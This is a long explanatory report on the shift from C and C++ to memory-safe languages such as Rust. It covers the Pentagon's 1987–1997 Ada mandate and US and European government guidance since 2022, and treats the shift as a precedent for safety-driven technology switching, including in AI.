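# The migration from C and C++ to memory-safe languages as a precedent for safety-driven switching

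## Memory safety, and why C and C++ are hard to leave

C and C++ are closely related programming languages. C dates from the early 1970s and C++ from the 1980s. Operating system kernels, web browsers, databases and the firmware inside cars and routers consist largely of C and C++ code. Both languages give the programmer direct control over the computer's memory, which makes programs fast and small. Neither language checks that the programmer uses this control correctly, and attackers have used programmers' mistakes to break into computers for decades.

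A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory it should not, such as memory past the end of an array or memory it has already released. A memory-safe language enforces this by default, through its compiler (the tool that turns source code into machine instructions) or its runtime (support code that runs alongside the program). Java, C#, Go, Python, Swift and Rust are memory-safe languages. Since 2022, governments and large firms have pressed software makers to move to them from C and C++, and some makers have started.

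*The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in four other countries, illustrates the problem with a program that tries to read item 11, or item −1, from a list of ten. Unless the developer or the language prevents this, the program may get back data from some other list.

### A password check that anyone can pass

Even a C program of about a dozen lines can go wrong, as Dan Wallach, a program manager at DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), showed in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, a keynote at the NDSS 2026 security conference. Wallach's example reserves eight bytes of memory, called a buffer, for the password that the user types, and a number named "success" that starts at zero. The program copies the typed text into the buffer, compares it with the right password, and sets "success"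 to one if they match. It then prints a welcome if "success" is anything other than zero.

The flaw is in the copying step, which can write past the end of the buffer, an error called a buffer overflow. C marks the end of a text with a zero byte, and the standard copying function continues until it reaches that byte, even if the destination is too small. If the compiler has placed "success" directly after the buffer and the user types the letter "a" nine times, the first eight letters fill the buffer and the ninth goes into "success", which then holds 97, the code for "a". The comparison with the password fails, but nothing sets "success" back to zero, so the program prints its welcome message.

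Even the right password overflows the eight-byte buffer, because it has eight letters followed by a zero byte. That ninth byte replaces a byte that was already zero, so the overflow does no harm. A tester who tried the right password and a few short wrong ones would conclude that the program worked.

Such a write is undefined behavior, meaning that the C standard makes no promise about what the program does afterward. Another version of the compiler might arrange memory differently, and the same bug might do nothing for years. The bug can also do much worse than skip a password check. If the bytes past the buffer hold the address at which the program will continue, an attacker who overwrites them can make it run instructions of the attacker's choosing. The Rust Project, the volunteer organization that develops Rust, notes that such exploits typically give the attacker complete control of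 the machine. Reading past the end of a buffer is also dangerous. In the Heartbleed bug of 2014, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, exposed sensitive memory to attackers because it used a length supplied by the other party without checking it.

The other main kind of memory bug comes from using memory at the wrong time. Programs request memory as they run and give it back, or "free" it, when they are done. In a use after free, a program frees some memory but keeps a pointer to it (its address) and later uses that pointer. By then the memory may hold something else. If an attacker can get their own data placed there, the program treats that data as its own. These bugs are hard to spot because the freeing and the later use can be thousands of lines apart, and each can look correct.

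### Two ways to prevent memory bugs

Java, C# and Go prevent both kinds of bug with automatic memory management and checks at run time. Every array stores its length, and the program compares each index with that length before it touches memory. A bad index produces an error instead of a stray read or write. Programmers don't free memory by hand. Instead, a part of the runtime called a garbage collector reclaims only data that the program can no longer reach. Python and Swift rely mainly on counting the references to each object, and free it when the count falls to zero.

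Garbage collection is a good tradeoff for most software, and a large share of business and web software uses it, but it suits kernels and firmware badly. A garbage collector takes processor time, needs spare memory to work well, and can pause the program at times the programmer did not choose. A kernel has to respond to hardware within microseconds. It also allocates memory to all other programs, so it cannot rely on a runtime that needs an operating system underneath. A small controller may have only a few tens of kilobytes of memory, too little for the runtime alone. Researchers have written experimental kernels in garbage-collected languages, including Microsoft's Singularity, but none has displaced a C kernel in wide use. Ada, an older language with bounds checks and no need for a garbage collector, came closer, but it left manual memory freeing largely unchecked.

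For a long time, developers working on the lowest layers of software could not follow the advice to use a memory-safe language. That changed with Rust, which reached version 1.0 in 2015. Rust is about as fast as C and needs no garbage collector, because its compiler works out in advance when the program should free each piece of memory.

It does so through rules about ownership. Every value has exactly one owner, normally a variable. When the block of code containing the owner ends, the program frees the value, using instructions the compiler inserted. Assigning the value to another variable transfers ownership, and the compiler then rejects any further use of the old variable. This prevents two owners from each freeing the same value.

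Other parts of the program may borrow a value by taking a reference to it. At any moment, a value may have many references that only read it or a single reference that can change it, but never both. No reference may outlast the value it points to. A part of the compiler called the borrow checker enforces these rules.

The rule about changes prevents a common mistake. Suppose a program holds a reference to the first item of a list and then appends a new item. If the list has run out of room, appending moves the whole list to a larger area and frees the old one, so the reference now points at freed memory. A C++ compiler accepts this program. Rust's compiler rejects it because appending changes the list while a read-only reference to it still exists. This check happens before the program runs, so it doesn't slow the program down.

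The compiler cannot check every array access, because it often cannot know the index in advance. Rust therefore does what Java does, storing the array's length and checking the index at run time. A failed check causes a "panic", a controlled stop. Wallach's keynote includes a Rust version of the password program, in which the typed text is a string that carries its own length, so there is no fixed buffer to overflow. A panic can still disrupt a service, however. Wallach traces an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 to Rust code that panicked when an expected value was missing.

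### What Rust guarantees, and on what condition

Some necessary work does not fit the ownership rules. For example, a driver has to write to a device's control register at a fixed address, and a program may have to call a library written in C, which the Rust compiler cannot check. For such cases, Rust lets programmers mark code with the word "unsafe". In that code the compiler permits a few extra operations, such as following an unchecked pointer, and the programmer is responsible for memory safety. Programmers usually wrap a small piece of unsafe code in a function that safe code may call. The function's author promises that no call from safe code can cause a memory error. Much of Rust's standard library works this way, including the growable list in the example above.

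The guarantee is therefore conditional. A program written entirely in safe Rust has no undefined behavior if all the unsafe code beneath it, in its libraries and in the standard library, keeps its promises, and if the compiler itself applies the rules correctly. The condition is strict. As Bae, Kim and colleagues put it in *RUDRA*, one bug in any piece of unsafe code breaks the guarantee for the whole program. (There are oddities outside the language too. On Linux a safe Rust program can open a special file that stands for its own memory and write whatever it likes there.)

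Yechan Bae tested this condition on Rust's core and standard libraries, on which nearly every Rust program depends. Bae's *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (2026), published on 9 November by Microsoft's FORGE Lab, reports several memory safety bugs in these libraries, some of which could let code written entirely in safe Rust trigger undefined behavior. The lab found the bugs with Hyenas, the research version of an AI system that scans software for vulnerabilities.

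Bae traces the bugs to unsafe code that relied on one of three unwarranted assumptions. The first was that other code would not panic. When a panic interrupts a function halfway through an update, the cleanup that follows can run on half-finished data and, for example, free the same memory twice. The second was that code supplied by the library's users would behave correctly. A user might write, in safe Rust, a sequence that reports a length of ten but yields twelve items, and unsafe code that reserved room for ten will overflow that space. The third was that the underlying system would behave as expected.

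Bae had already worked on two of these patterns at Georgia Tech, where the RUDRA project scanned 43,000 Rust packages for panics at the wrong moment, misplaced trust in user-supplied code, and a third pattern that involves sharing data between threads. It found 264 previously unknown memory safety bugs, two of them in the standard library. Five years later, the same kinds of mistakes were still present in a library that Rust's most expert programmers maintain. Bae concludes that Rust's safety standard is hard to meet but worth keeping.

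The compiler can fail as well. On 13 October 2026 a contributor reported an 11-year-old bug in Rust's borrow checker. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) explains that the compiler can let short-lived data into a structure even if the programmer has declared that it accepts only data that lasts for the whole run of the program. Exploiting this takes deliberately hostile code, so accidents are unlikely. The bug matters most to services that compile and run Rust code from strangers and treat the absence of unsafe code as proof that the program is harmless.

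In December the AI company Anthropic described another such hole in *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). Anthropic had asked its model Claude to prove that safe Rust is safe, but the attempt produced counterexamples. One of them, described in Faisal's *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (2026), is a five-line program in safe Rust that reads freed memory. The compiler had accepted such programs since 2019. Rust's maintainers count around 178 similar issues still open.

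Efforts to close the gap by proof have made some progress. Amazon's cloud division and the Rust Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, have run a contest since November 2024 to verify Rust's standard library, which has roughly 34,000 functions. Handwritten proofs stalled after about a year, having covered a small fraction of the library. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) reports that a tool then generated 16,748 proof setups automatically, of which 11,970 passed. These proofs cover certain kinds of undefined behavior, such as out-of-bounds access and the use of dangling pointers, but do not rule out every kind.

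Rust is still safer than C. When a Rust program corrupts memory, the fault is almost always in code marked "unsafe", and occasionally in the compiler, so people know where to look, whereas in C or C++ it could be in any line. Kobzol argues in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* (2026) that raw counts of published vulnerabilities hide this difference. Rust developers treat a library as faulty if safe code could conceivably misuse it to cause a memory error, even if no real program does. In C, almost any library function can corrupt memory if the caller passes it a bad pointer, and developers by convention blame the caller.

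Memory safety also doesn't prevent other kinds of bugs. The security researcher Sergey Gordeychik ran AI agents over popular Rust projects and reported 63 confirmed findings by early August in *rust-in-peace* (2026). They included crashes on hostile input, extreme slowdowns on certain inputs, and ordinary logic errors, along with some memory bugs in unsafe code.

### Where the 70 percent figure comes from

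The claim that memory bugs cause 70 percent of vulnerabilities appears in almost every argument for leaving C and C++. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use, and published ones get an identifier called a CVE number. The figure comes from Microsoft, which sorted the vulnerabilities in its own products by cause. According to CISA, the count covers CVEs from 2006 to 2018. Microsoft Research describes it as the share of security bugs that Microsoft fixes and gives a CVE number each year. Google found about the same share among the more serious security bugs in Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser.

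The figure measures a share of known vulnerabilities in a few very large products written mostly in C and C++. It does not describe software in general, and a product written in Java would have a far lower share. It also does not measure a share of attacks, since stolen passwords and fraudulent emails do not receive CVE numbers. The number closest to real attacks in CISA's guidance comes from Google's Project Zero team, which attributed 67 percent of the zero-day vulnerabilities of 2021 (flaws that attackers know about before the maker has a fix) to memory bugs. People often omit these qualifications. For example, the Rust Project's 2026 roadmap cites 70 percent of vulnerabilities without specifying which products the figure covers.

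The figure is reliable within its limits, and it stayed high despite years of effort to lower it. Microsoft's security team wrote in *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) that tools and guidance were demonstrably not preventing these bugs. Under the heading "We've tried everything!", Wallach's keynote lists a dozen countermeasures, including developer training, automated testing with random input, and sandboxes that confine a compromised program. Hardware that detects bad memory accesses is now reaching consumer devices, but it doesn't protect the machines people already own. On Android, however, where Google has moved new code to memory-safe languages, the share fell below 20 percent in 2025 (Vander Stoep, 2025).

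### What keeps C and C++ in place

The largest obstacle is the amount of C and C++ code that already works. Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting one billion lines would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line, and adds that neither open-source projects nor companies have that kind of money for old software. Many old programs also lack thorough tests, and often the code itself is the only full description of what the program should do. A rewrite therefore risks breaking odd, undocumented behavior that other programs depend on.

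Hardware support also keeps some projects on C. A company that designs a new processor normally supplies a C compiler with it, because customers cannot use the chip otherwise. Rust's main compiler uses LLVM, a shared set of compiler components that supports the common processor families but not some older and specialized ones that C compilers still support. If a project runs on that hardware, adopting Rust means dropping the users who depend on it.

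Compiled programs also need a binary interface, a convention for how one piece of compiled code calls another, including where the arguments go and how data is laid out in memory. Operating systems offer their services through C's convention, and nearly every other language can use it. Rust has no stable convention of its own, so even two Rust components that ship separately usually communicate through C's. Rust's compiler cannot check the C code being called, so calls into C count as unsafe code. Connecting Rust to C++ is harder still, because many C++ features have no counterpart in C's convention. The Rust Foundation's *Rust/C++ Interop Initiative* (2026) still reported a wide range of unfinished tasks in September.

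Training and certification also make C and C++ hard to leave. Several generations of engineers learned C at university and have spent their careers dealing with its pitfalls, and CISA's guidance lists computer science education among the difficulties of a transition. Rust's compiler rejects designs that newcomers have used successfully for years. Wallach expects hiring to get easier as Rust spreads. Makers of cars, aircraft and trains also have to meet safety standards that cover development tools as well as the product. By early 2026, several vendors sold versions of Rust qualified under the standard for cars, but vendors were still planning qualified versions for aircraft, rail and space.

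These obstacles reinforce each other. Chip makers supply C compilers because their customers have C code, and the customers keep writing C because the compilers, libraries and engineers are available. A better language is not enough to break this circle, and a single firm that switches pays the whole cost while most of the software around it stays the same.

Some people who work on AI safety want developers to replace today's neural networks with designs that people can verify or understand. Nobody can prove how today's networks will behave, and their inner workings are hard to trace. Replacing them would mean giving up a dominant technology that works, largely for the sake of safety. The move away from C and C++ is a similar switch, and it has gone on long enough to show how much effort such a switch takes and what gets people to make it.

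## The Pentagon's Ada mandate, 1987 to 1997

A large enough buyer could try to break the cycle that keeps C and C++ in use by accepting only software written in a safer language. The US Department of Defense tried this with Ada, decades before governments began pressing suppliers over memory safety in 2022. It paid for the language's design, required Ada for most new military software from 1987, and dropped the requirement in 1997.

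### Hundreds of languages, then one

The department's original problem was cost, not security. The total cost of its computer systems rose by 51 percent between 1968 and 1973, even as hardware got much cheaper, according to *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a National Research Council study that the department commissioned. Costs rose partly because the services and their contractors kept inventing languages. Nobody ever made a thorough count, but the council cites an estimate of at least 450 languages and dialects, while a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, *Status, Costs, and Issues Associated With Defense's Implementation of Ada* (1989), puts the number at over 300. Each language needed its own tools and trained staff, and often only the company that had built a system could maintain it.

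In 1975 the department started a project to define a single language for embedded systems, which are computers built into larger equipment such as missiles. The requirements went through several drafts, from Strawman to the final version, Steelman, in 1978. Steelman called for a language that avoided error-prone features and let tools detect as many mistakes as possible. No existing language had met the earlier drafts, so in 1977 the department hired four companies to produce competing designs. It kept two designs for a second round and in 1979 chose the one by Jean Ichbiah's team at Cii-Honeywell Bull.

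Ada catches some errors when the program is compiled and others when it runs. A programmer can declare feet and meters as separate types, and the compiler then rejects a line that adds one to the other, even though the computer stores both as ordinary numbers. At run time, Ada checks every array index and every use of a pointer that might be empty. A failed check raises an exception, which the programmer can handle with recovery code. Copying a nine-letter password into an eight-letter Ada string would therefore raise an exception instead of overwriting the next variable. The main remaining gap is freeing memory manually, with a procedure called Unchecked_Deallocation. Many embedded programs avoid this by reserving all their memory at the start.

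### The rule and its exceptions

Ada became a military standard in 1980, but projects were slow to adopt it. In 1983 Under Secretary Richard DeLauer ordered its use in all new mission-critical programs, starting in 1984. Many contracts still used other languages, and in 1987 the Defense Department issued two stricter directives. Directive 3405.2, in March, made Ada the single language for computers in weapon systems. Directive 3405.1, *Computer Programming Language Policy* (1987), followed on 2 April and covered all of the department's software. Intelligence, command and weapon systems had to use Ada. So did other software, unless another approved language was more cost-effective over the software's whole life. The approved languages included COBOL, Fortran and Pascal, but not C.

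Systems already in full-scale development were exempt from the mandate until an upgrade replaced or added more than a third of the software. Commercial products that the department did not modify or maintain were also exempt. Any other project needed a waiver from its own service or agency to use another language, and the request had to include an analysis of risks and of the software's lifetime costs. Each waiver covered only one system or subsystem.

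Few projects requested waivers from the Ada requirement. GAO reported that between 1984 and 1987, under the earlier order, the Air Force received five requests for major programs and approved all of them, while the Army approved four out of ten. The Navy received 43 requests for programs on commercial computers, and by July 1988 it had approved 23 and denied two. The Navy did not ask for waivers for its custom-built shipboard and aircraft computers because the tools for writing Ada on those machines did not exist until late 1988.

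Congress acted because its committees thought that too many systems still used other languages and that this was delaying Ada's savings. Section 8092 of the defense appropriations act, passed in October 1990, required Ada for all of the department's software after 1 June 1991 "where cost effective", unless a designated official granted an exemption. The Air Force interpreted that qualification in an April 1991 memo, circulated as *Air Force's Interpretation of Ada "Cost Effective Policy"*, which treated Ada as the norm and cost-effectiveness as grounds for an exception. GAO's *Defense Policies and Plans for Implementing Ada* (1991) found that the services still applied different waiver rules. One required a waiver for any non-Ada code, while another required it only above roughly 15 percent.

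Congress also acted without evidence that Ada would save money. Two years earlier, GAO had found that the department kept no complete list of its Ada projects and had not shown that Ada reduced costs.

### What the National Research Council found

By the mid-1990s the department had about 50 million lines of Ada in weapon and command systems, and another 8 million in systems such as payroll and logistics. Ada was the most common language for mission-critical software, but in 1994 it made up only 33 percent of the mission-critical code in conventional high-level languages. Another 37 percent was in other approved languages, 22 percent was in C, which the department had never approved, and 3 percent was in C++. Some of this code was older than the mandate, so the figures probably understate Ada's share of new work.

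The committee gathered what evidence it could on whether Ada was better. Its most carefully analyzed comparison came from Stephen Zeigler, who studied C and Ada code within one large project. Zeigler worked for Rational, a company that sold Ada tools. Donald Reifer, a software consultant, had figures from 190 military projects, but the underlying data were proprietary.

| Software | Defects per 1,000 lines (Ada / C / C++) | Cost per line (Ada / C / C++) |
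|---|---|---|
| Compilers and tools (Zeigler) | 0.10 / 0.68 / no figure | $6.60 / $10.50 / no figure |
| Embedded weapon systems (Reifer) | 0.30 / 0.80 / 0.60 | $150 / $175 / no figure |
| Military information systems (Reifer) | 3.00 / 6.00 / 4.00 | $30 / $25 / $25 |

Comparing languages by lines of code can be misleading, because a feature may take more lines in one language than in another. Zeigler found that Ada needed about 16 percent more lines per feature than C. After correcting for this, the National Research Council calculated that C cost 1.37 times as much per feature as Ada and had 5.9 times as many defects. The same programmers had worked in both languages, and Zeigler made a good case that neither their skill nor the difficulty of the code explained the gap. But they were a stable, highly experienced team, so the result might not hold for other teams.

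Other evidence was less favorable to Ada. Boeing used Ada for 70 percent of the new lines of code on its 777 airliner and found no correlation between a system's language and the number of problems in it. In telecommunications data, C++ did slightly better than Ada on both defects and cost, although the committee suspected that these results mostly reflected the method of converting lines of code into units of functionality. Zeigler and NASA's software laboratory both concluded that other factors, such as design and testing, mattered more than the language.

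The committee decided that the evidence supported a claim of fewer defects with Ada but was too weak to establish lower costs. That seems about right, though successful projects may have been more likely to report their data, and two of the committee's members came from firms that sold Ada products. The studies also counted defects of every kind, so they can't show how much of Ada's advantage came from preventing memory errors.

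The committee was much harsher about the waivers. The services had granted only 31 since 1992, although they approved most requests and most weapon code was not in Ada. The National Research Council concluded that many projects had ignored the rule. Managers feared that asking for a waiver would reflect badly on them, so some used Ada where it was a poor choice. Some projects rejected good tools for building graphical interfaces because the tools were not written in Ada or did not produce Ada code. The approving offices also lacked the expertise to judge as many requests as full compliance would have produced.

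The committee recommended keeping the requirement for "warfighting" software, such as weapon control and electronic warfare, and dropping it elsewhere. It proposed replacing the separate waiver with a peer review of each project's whole software plan. It also said the department should either spend about $15 million a year on Ada or drop the requirement entirely. More than half of the money would go to tools for critical military software, and $1.5 million to university courses. The department was then planning to cut its support from $10 million a year to almost nothing by the end of 1997.

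The National Research Council committee also wanted the department to use its purchasing power to get computer and component vendors to support Ada. In the mid-1980s most hardware makers had made sure their machines had an Ada compiler, but that responsibility had since shifted to individual contractors. The committee proposed that computers for warfighting software come with a competitively priced Ada compiler on delivery, and that databases and operating systems for such software come with an interface Ada programs could use.

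### The end of the mandate

Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary who had requested the study, accepted most of its advice but not the narrower mandate it proposed. Harbaugh (1997), in *(unverified) Ada mandate cancelled (Greg A would be proud)*, posted e-mails attributed to Paige that called the requirement the "lone contentious point of resentment" in the department's software process and promised support for the $15 million. Harbaugh could not vouch for the e-mails, but Paige's official decision matched them on the mandate. The memo *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (Paige, 1997), signed on 29 April, ended the requirement and the waivers. Projects would choose a language on engineering grounds, with Ada as one of the candidates.

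The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents contractors, had asked the committee to end the mandate, even though it said its members had benefited greatly from Ada, including through lower error rates. Some Ada vendors also welcomed the end of the mandate. A marketing executive at Rational told the trade journalist John Keller that it could reduce the hostility many engineers felt toward a language forced on them.

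In June 1998, Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* reported that the department would close the office, which had promoted Ada since 1980. The office's annual budget was about $4 million, far below what the committee had recommended for Ada as a whole.

### Why the rule did not hold

Poor compilers were much of the reason Ada got off to a slow start. The language was difficult to compile, and for several years after 1980 its compilers were slow, unreliable and expensive. The Army spent more than $32 million on its own Ada tools before ending the project in 1986. By 1996, however, Ada compilers were about as good as those for other languages, and one of them, GNAT, was free. Bad tools therefore can't be the direct reason the Pentagon dropped the mandate in 1997, but they did lasting harm to Ada's reputation. Many organizations had evaluated Ada in the mid-1980s and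 rejected it, and by the time it improved they had invested in something else.

The growth of the commercial market is a better explanation. The department dominated the software business when it commissioned Ada, and most of its programs were custom-built. By the 1990s it was one large customer among many, and its projects relied on commercial operating systems and databases. These products usually came with an interface for C programs, while the Ada version arrived months or years later and often cost more. By one estimate, Ada accounted for 2 percent of US software applications. The department could no longer steer the companies whose products its projects needed, even though it could tell those projects which language to use.

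This explanation works less well for weapons, where there was little commercial software to buy and Ada still made up only about a third of the code. Weak enforcement helps explain that low share. According to Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996), neither Paige nor any other Pentagon official had cracked down on developers who skipped the waiver. In the discussion that Harbaugh started, Robert Dewar, whose company supported GNAT, described a call from the director of a large military project who needed to translate Ada into C++. The team preferred Ada, but the general in charge had insisted on C++.

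People wanted to evade the rule partly because the department chose contractors largely on development cost, while Ada's promised savings came years later, in maintenance. Dave Wood, a product manager at the Ada vendor Aonix, proposed in the same discussion that bids using Ada get a 20 percent advantage on the software price. He reasoned that if the government believed Ada saved money, it should be willing to pay for it up front. The department never tested the idea at scale, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

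Programmers trained in Ada were also scarce. Fewer than 5 percent of professional programmers in the United States knew the language, and only 6 of the 53 leading computer science departments offered courses in it. In a sample of newspaper job advertisements, Ada accounted for under 3 percent of the mentions of languages and tools, while C and C++ each accounted for more than 23 percent. The shortage seems to have been mostly a result of low demand from employers, since students learn what employers ask for. Still, the number of institutions that used Ada in introductory computing courses rose from 57 to 147 between 1993 and 1996, when the department was funding Ada courses.

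The commercial market was the most important factor, because it also explains the late interfaces and much of the shortage of programmers. But the department made its position worse by imposing the rule before the tools were ready, giving contractors little financial reason to follow it, and planning to withdraw its support while the rule was still in force.

### Where Ada survived

Drew Hamilton, then director of the Ada Joint Program Office, defended the mandate in an interview with Kempe (1997), *End of Mandate Q&A with AJPO Director Hamilton*. He argued that it had drawn attention to real problems with programming languages, and that features pioneered in Ada were appearing in commercial languages. He also pointed out that the waivers existed so that nobody had to use Ada where it made no engineering sense.

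Ada also outlived the mandate in fields where a software error can kill people. Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in 1998 with driverless trains, and engineers generated the Ada code for its safety software from a design they had proved mathematically. Aviation developers have used both Ada and SPARK, a subset of Ada without the features that are hard to analyze. SPARK programmers state what each procedure requires and must deliver, and tools try to prove that the code meets those conditions and can never make errors such as indexing past the end of an array. Lockheed Martin used SPARK in its C-130J transport aircraft, and Britain's air traffic control service used it in a system that warns controllers of possible conflicts between flights.

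These users show that Ada was a sound choice for critical software, but they don't show that the mandate was justified. Boeing chose Ada as its preferred language for commercial aircraft in 1985, when no Pentagon directive applied to its airliners. It wanted to replace the mixture of languages used on its earlier 757 and 767, and it spent years preparing its suppliers through joint meetings and compiler evaluations. Even so, Boeing told the National Research Council that it had underestimated the need for retraining. But the mandate probably helped such users indirectly, because military demand paid for much of the compiler industry they relied on.

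## US and European government pressure since 2022

In 1997 the Pentagon stopped telling contractors which programming language to use. US security agencies took up the question again in 2022, this time because of attacks rather than maintenance costs. By 2025 they had published five main documents urging software makers to move away from C and C++, all of them non-binding. Federal purchasing rules did bind suppliers for a while, but they covered how companies developed software, not which language they used. The European Union doesn't prescribe a language either. It holds companies responsible for insecure products and lets them decide how to make those products secure.

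### The guidance, from 2022 to 2025

The NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency, published the first document on 10 November 2022 for people who develop or run software (NSA, 2022). The revised version, *Software Memory Safety* (2023), advised organizations only to "consider making a strategic shift" to a memory-safe language when possible. It listed nine such languages, including Ada, and acknowledged the drawbacks of switching. Programmers need training and work less efficiently at first, and newly hired experts in the new language still have to learn the old code. Checking every array access also takes processor time, although checks written by hand in C can take a similar amount. For code that stays in C or C++, the NSA recommended using several testing tools, because even the best tools for scanning source code find only some of the memory bugs in very simple programs.

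In December 2023 CISA, NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand published *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps*, addressed to senior executives at every software manufacturer. The paper urged each company to publish a roadmap showing customers how it would reduce and eventually eliminate the memory-unsafe code in its products. The roadmap should set dates for phases such as comparing languages, running a pilot project and finding the most dangerous old code. It should also give a date after which the company would write new code only in a memory-safe language, which would cap the number of possible memory bugs even if nobody changed the old code. Industrial Cyber's *Global security agencies push for memory safe roadmaps to address software vulnerabilities* lists the remaining parts, including plans for training developers and dealing with outside libraries.

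The agencies wanted the chief executive or another business leader to sign the roadmap, because they regarded memory bugs as a problem of business strategy. They advised companies to start with small new projects and then replace self-contained components. A team could run the old and new versions of a component side by side and retire the old one once their outputs consistently matched. The agencies recommended giving priority to code that handles secret keys, network connections or material from users. They admitted that the move would take years and significant investment, and that most developers would have to keep using both safe and unsafe languages for the foreseeable future.

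The third document, *Back to the Building Blocks*, came from the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) in February 2024. It addressed software and hardware makers and academic researchers. It argued that fixing known vulnerabilities one at a time leaves the undiscovered ones in place, so makers should try to remove whole classes of bugs. It described three ways to do this.

The White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) preferred memory-safe languages for all new products where they are feasible and for the riskiest parts of old ones. It gave spacecraft as an example of where they might not be feasible yet. Garbage collection is as poorly suited to flight software as it is to kernels, and ONCD noted that nobody had yet proven Rust in space systems.

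For such cases ONCD suggested hardware protection. With memory tagging, the system gives each piece of memory a tag when a program requests it, and the processor raises an error if the program later tries to access that memory with a different tag. This catches many memory bugs, though ONCD warned against treating it as complete protection. A more ambitious design, CHERI, changes how software accesses memory. According to CISA, the British government put £70 million into developing CHERI, alongside £117 million from industry.

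The third route was formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software meets a stated requirement. A compiler can check the proof each time a developer builds the program, or the developer can use components that someone else has already verified. Formal methods can also rule out bugs unrelated to memory, but few developers use these techniques.

Much of the rest of ONCD's report was about measuring software security. ONCD argued that customers do not demand more secure software because they cannot tell which software is secure, so makers have too little reason to invest in security. It asked researchers to develop better measures and conceded that experts had failed to solve the problem for decades. A supplier can at least disclose which language it used, and a buyer can understand that, which may be part of why the choice of language appeals to policymakers.

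According to the White House, the appropriations committees of both chambers of Congress required ONCD to brief them on memory safety, and Senators Gary Peters and Ron Wyden told the office about their own legislative efforts. DFRLab's *The Great Despiser* (2024) noted that policymakers were adding memory safety to proposed legislation. None of this created a general legal duty for software makers to use a memory-safe language.

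*Product Security Bad Practices* (2024), published by CISA and the FBI in October 2024, introduced the first deadline. It lists practices that makers of software for critical infrastructure should avoid. The agencies called it dangerous to national security to start a new product line in C or C++ when a suitable memory-safe language was readily available. They said the same of failing to publish a memory-safety roadmap for existing products by 1 January 2026, unless the maker had announced that support would end before 2030. However, they stated that the document "imposes no requirement."

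CISA and the FBI revised the list after receiving 78 public comments. Their *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), published in January, changed the date to "by the end of 2025" and moved it from the description of the bad practice to the recommended action. The first version had accepted hardware protection as an alternative to a memory-safe language. The second recommended memory-safe languages for new product lines, but added a note acknowledging that migration takes significant time and resources. The note suggested that companies protect old code with compiler or hardware measures while writing new components in a safer language. CISA (2025) also encouraged software makers outside critical infrastructure to follow the list.

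The fifth document, a joint guide by NSA and CISA, came out in June 2025 under the Trump administration. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) still described memory-safe languages as central to Secure by Design, the agency's campaign to get manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security. But the guide was softer in tone than the list of bad practices. NSA (2025) urged organizations to consider whether switching was practical for them and said they did not need to rewrite all their existing code. The guide explained how to connect new code to old and how to make C and C++ safer where switching was not feasible. It also pointed to TRACTOR, DARPA's program to translate C into Rust automatically. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA and CISA Urge Adoption of Memory Safe Languages for Safety*, the agencies thought the remaining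 problems with performance and interoperability could be overcome.

### A deadline without a count

There appears to be no public count of how many companies met the January 2026 date. CISA and the FBI had not asked companies to submit their roadmaps or said they would keep a list of those that published one, so a customer who wanted to know whether its suppliers had done so had to check each one.

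Google explained its memory safety strategy in a white paper in March 2024, seven months before the agencies set a deadline, so the deadline can't have prompted it. The number of published plans would also be a poor measure of changes to the code itself, because a company can publish a plan or move to Rust without doing the other.

CISA was in a poor position to follow up anyway. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who had helped lead Secure by Design, left in April 2025, and the agency lost roughly a third of its staff that year. Work on memory safety continued after they left, as the June guide shows. But a voluntary deadline depends on someone calling companies, praising those that comply and embarrassing those that don't, and the people most likely to do this had left.

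The effect of the cuts is hard to judge because the deadline was weak from the start. Suppliers that ignored it lost no contracts and paid no fines. The Ada mandate was stronger because it required projects to get a waiver to use another language, though many evaded it.

### Objections to the evidence

Some engineers thought the agencies were focusing on the wrong problem. Hackaday's *The White House Memory Safety Appeal Is A Security Red Herring* (2024) complained that the government's claims about memory bugs could always be traced to Microsoft and Google. It looked at the vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited most in 2022. The most exploited, in a Fortinet product for remote access, came from a failure to restrict which files a user could reach. Log4Shell came from careless handling of input in the logging library Log4j, even though Log4j is written in Java, a memory-safe language.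 Hackaday also argued that programmers can prevent most memory bugs in modern C++ by avoiding its older C features, and it criticized ONCD for ignoring Ada.

A broader count supports part of this complaint. According to The Stack's *Rewrite it in Rust*, the security company Horizon3.ai analyzed the flaws that CISA added in 2023 to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. Memory corruption accounted for only 19.5 percent. Nearly half came from what the company called insecure exposed functions, where a program lets attackers reach a dangerous operation, such as running system commands.

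The same analysis also found that attackers had used 75 percent of the memory bugs it examined as zero-days. Such attacks usually do more widespread damage because customers have no patch to install yet. A simple count therefore understates the harm from memory bugs, though nobody has worked out by how much.

The 19.5 percent is also consistent with the 70 percent that Microsoft and Google found in their own products, because CISA's catalog covers products of every kind, many of them already written in memory-safe languages. The 70 percent is more relevant to a company with a large C++ product, while a government estimating how much hacking would stop if everyone switched would learn more from the 19.5 percent.

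The agencies did not always distinguish vulnerabilities in memory-unsafe code from vulnerabilities in software generally. ONCD said only that, in some cases, "up to" 70 percent of vulnerabilities in memory-unsafe languages were memory bugs. The 2023 roadmap guidance went further and called memory bugs the most prevalent type of disclosed vulnerability in software generally. Its evidence came from Microsoft, Google and Firefox maker Mozilla, all of which maintain large C++ products. In one analysis, 32 of Mozilla's 34 critical or high-severity bugs were memory bugs. ONCD also called memory-safe languages, in most cases, "the most efficient way to substantially improve software security". The figures don't establish that, because they measure how common memory bugs are, not how much effort it takes to prevent them compared with other bugs.

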